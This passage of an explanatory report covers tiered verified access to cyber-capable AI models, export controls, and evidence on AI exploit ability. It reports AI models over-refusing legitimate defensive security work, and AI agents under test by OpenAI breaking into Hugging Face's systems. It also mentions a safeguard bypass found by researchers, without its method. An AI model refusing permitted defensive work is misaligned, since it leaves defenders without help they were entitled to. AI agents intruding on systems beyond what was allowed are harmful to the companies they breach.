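| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing | Approval for this tier, and separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

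All three Anthropic tiers include Mythos 5.2, so a freelance researcher who has a passport and a paid plan can apply to use the kind of model that only about 50 organisations had in April. The researcher would have more safeguards on their access than a professional attack team. Existing Glasswing members are moving to Specialized Access.

Both companies also set security requirements for customers, because anyone who steals an approved login gets a less restricted model. From 15 December, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login and stop allowing long-lived access keys. These rules can exclude honest people. According to OpenAI, individuals lose access if they no longer have a suitable hardware key registered, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. The company also removed some approved Blue users because of an error in its verification process, and they had to apply again.

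OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models at different access tiers completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. The public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model with Blue access completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a security-trained version for Red users, completed 95.0%. Blue access removes the filters around the model but not the model's own refusals. The figures don't show how much legitimate work the public version blocks, because OpenAI chose the kind of requests that the public version is supposed to refuse.

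On one benchmark, GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits. It did worse on OpenAI's test of finding flaws and reporting them well, possibly because its reports were shorter. A team that mainly wants to find and fix flaws in its own code may therefore gain little from GPT-5.6-Cyber, the more restricted model.

Ordinary threat modelling shouldn't need verification. In October, Anthropic listed it among the tasks anyone can use its public models for, along with code review and finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code. Verified users also give up some privacy, since Anthropic normally requires them to let it store their data, and keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the 30-day rule also covered the public Fable 5.

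### Leaving attack material out of training

Verification is of little use for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. The Chinese company Moonshot instead removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

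The removal raised the share of the test that the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still scored 48 percentage points higher than its predecessor, compared with 57.5 points higher without the removal, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. This fits Anthropic's account that Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. A developer can't remove those improvements without making the model worse at ordinary work.

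Removing data doesn't require checking anyone's identity, and it still has some effect after people download the model. However, somebody with enough skill and computing power could train the model further on the missing material. Defenders lose the same knowledge as attackers, and The Next Web's figures don't show whether the model also became worse at finding or repairing flaws.

### The US government's part

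An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order, which CyberScoop describes as scaled back, disclaims any licensing requirement.

Ten days later, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been released three days earlier. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality immediately, so it withdrew both models from everyone. On 26 June, some US organisations got permission to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

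The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says its later tests showed that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, while defenders lost access to both models for at least two weeks. But Anthropic has an interest in playing down the problem, and officials didn't have those test results when they had to decide. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

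Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. It also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that depends on one restricted model therefore risks suddenly losing access to it, and companies outside the United States have even less control over this. Anthropic has asked for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, which would at least make such decisions easier to predict.

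### Can public models do the same work?

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* argues that restricting access to Mythos only inconveniences defenders if public models are just as capable. The company gave two public models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, five cases that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos Preview could do. Each model had three attempts per case.

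Opus 4.6 found the flaws in two operating systems, FreeBSD and OpenBSD, and in the encryption library Botan on every attempt. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD and Botan flaws every time but never found the OpenBSD one. Both models got only partial results on the video program FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. In total, the two models reproduced the flaw in 15 of 30 attempts.

Vidoc gave the models a great deal of help by telling them which file to examine, knowing that it contained a serious flaw. In the FreeBSD case, the model divided the file into 42 pieces, and a separate agent searched each one. Vidoc stresses that its staff didn't choose the pieces, which is a fair answer to the suspicion that they pointed the agents at the faulty lines. In the Botan case, the instructions also named a second file that the agent could consult, although the model may have suggested it during the planning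 step.

A real search starts with thousands of files, most of them without a serious flaw. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rank the files by how promising they looked, made many attempts in parallel, and had a second reviewer remove weak findings. Vidoc tested only part of this process. It spent less than $30 to scan each file, which is cheap if the right file is known, but at $30 a file, one pass through a 5,000-file project would cost $150,000. Vidoc also doesn't report how many false alarms its agents raised, so it is unclear how easily someone who didn't already know the real flaws could have picked them out.

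Vidoc also did not try to build the full exploits, and it acknowledges that this may be where Mythos has a real advantage. Anthropic's own test on open-source projects supports this. The replication is good evidence that restricting Mythos doesn't stop attackers from using AI to find serious flaws, but it is weak evidence against the restriction, because attackers would gain most from Mythos when building exploits. Vidoc sells tools that organise and check AI findings, so it benefits if customers believe that the choice of model matters less than the system around it.

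Even if restrictions work now, open-weight models may make them pointless later. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. It warns that their growing abilities create a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", since a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

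The leading US models were still far ahead on difficult attacks. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports on a government test in which models had to break into a practice network step by step. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading US models step 28.5. Later steps were harder, so the difference in ability is probably larger than these averages suggest.

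Restrictions are usually defended as a way to gain time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* reports that in June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The delay helps only the organisations that use it to patch their software.

Restrictions might also slow down competitors. A US government adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's answers. If that is true, Fable's safeguards would have kept most hacking answers out of that training data, which could help explain why Kimi K3 lagged on exploits.

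### What refusals cost defenders

Leading models have refused many defenders' requests at high rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and OpenAI admits that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. It is harder to measure how much this lowers the quality of that work.

*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, May 2026) compared four open models with versions that other people had modified to refuse less. The 30 tasks included locating a planted flaw, proving that it could be triggered and checking a patch. Each model made 150 attempts, five at each task.

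| Model | Standard version succeeded | Less-restricted version succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The Gemma results are weaker evidence that refusals harm security work than they appear, because neither version of the 31B model refused anything in these runs. The standard version usually read the right file and then failed to name the faulty function. The less-restricted Gemma models also did much better on ordinary programming tasks, where safety refusals shouldn't matter, so the modifications may have changed more than the models' willingness to answer. The modified Llama often couldn't use the tools correctly.

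Telling the standard 31B model that the work was authorised didn't help either, and it failed all 50 attempts on a smaller set of tasks. David and Gervais conclude that refusal rates alone don't explain how security agents perform. Their experiment used small models that seldom or never refused, while the complaints concern leading models with filters around them, so it doesn't show that refusals are harmless.

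The best-known complaint comes from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff tried to analyse the logs, which were full of real attack commands, with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and any stolen passwords inside the company.

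SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* cites security chief Diana Kelley as saying that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around its safeguards. OpenAI had already been testing verified access for months, but a company under attack has little time to apply for it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio credits Daybreak Blue with fixing this problem.

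It does so only for companies that already have approval. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about four days, so even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access would have used up half of that time. *SEC536*, a page from the security training organisation SANS Institute, recommends testing a capable open-weight model before an incident, because responders may not have time to ask a provider for an exception.
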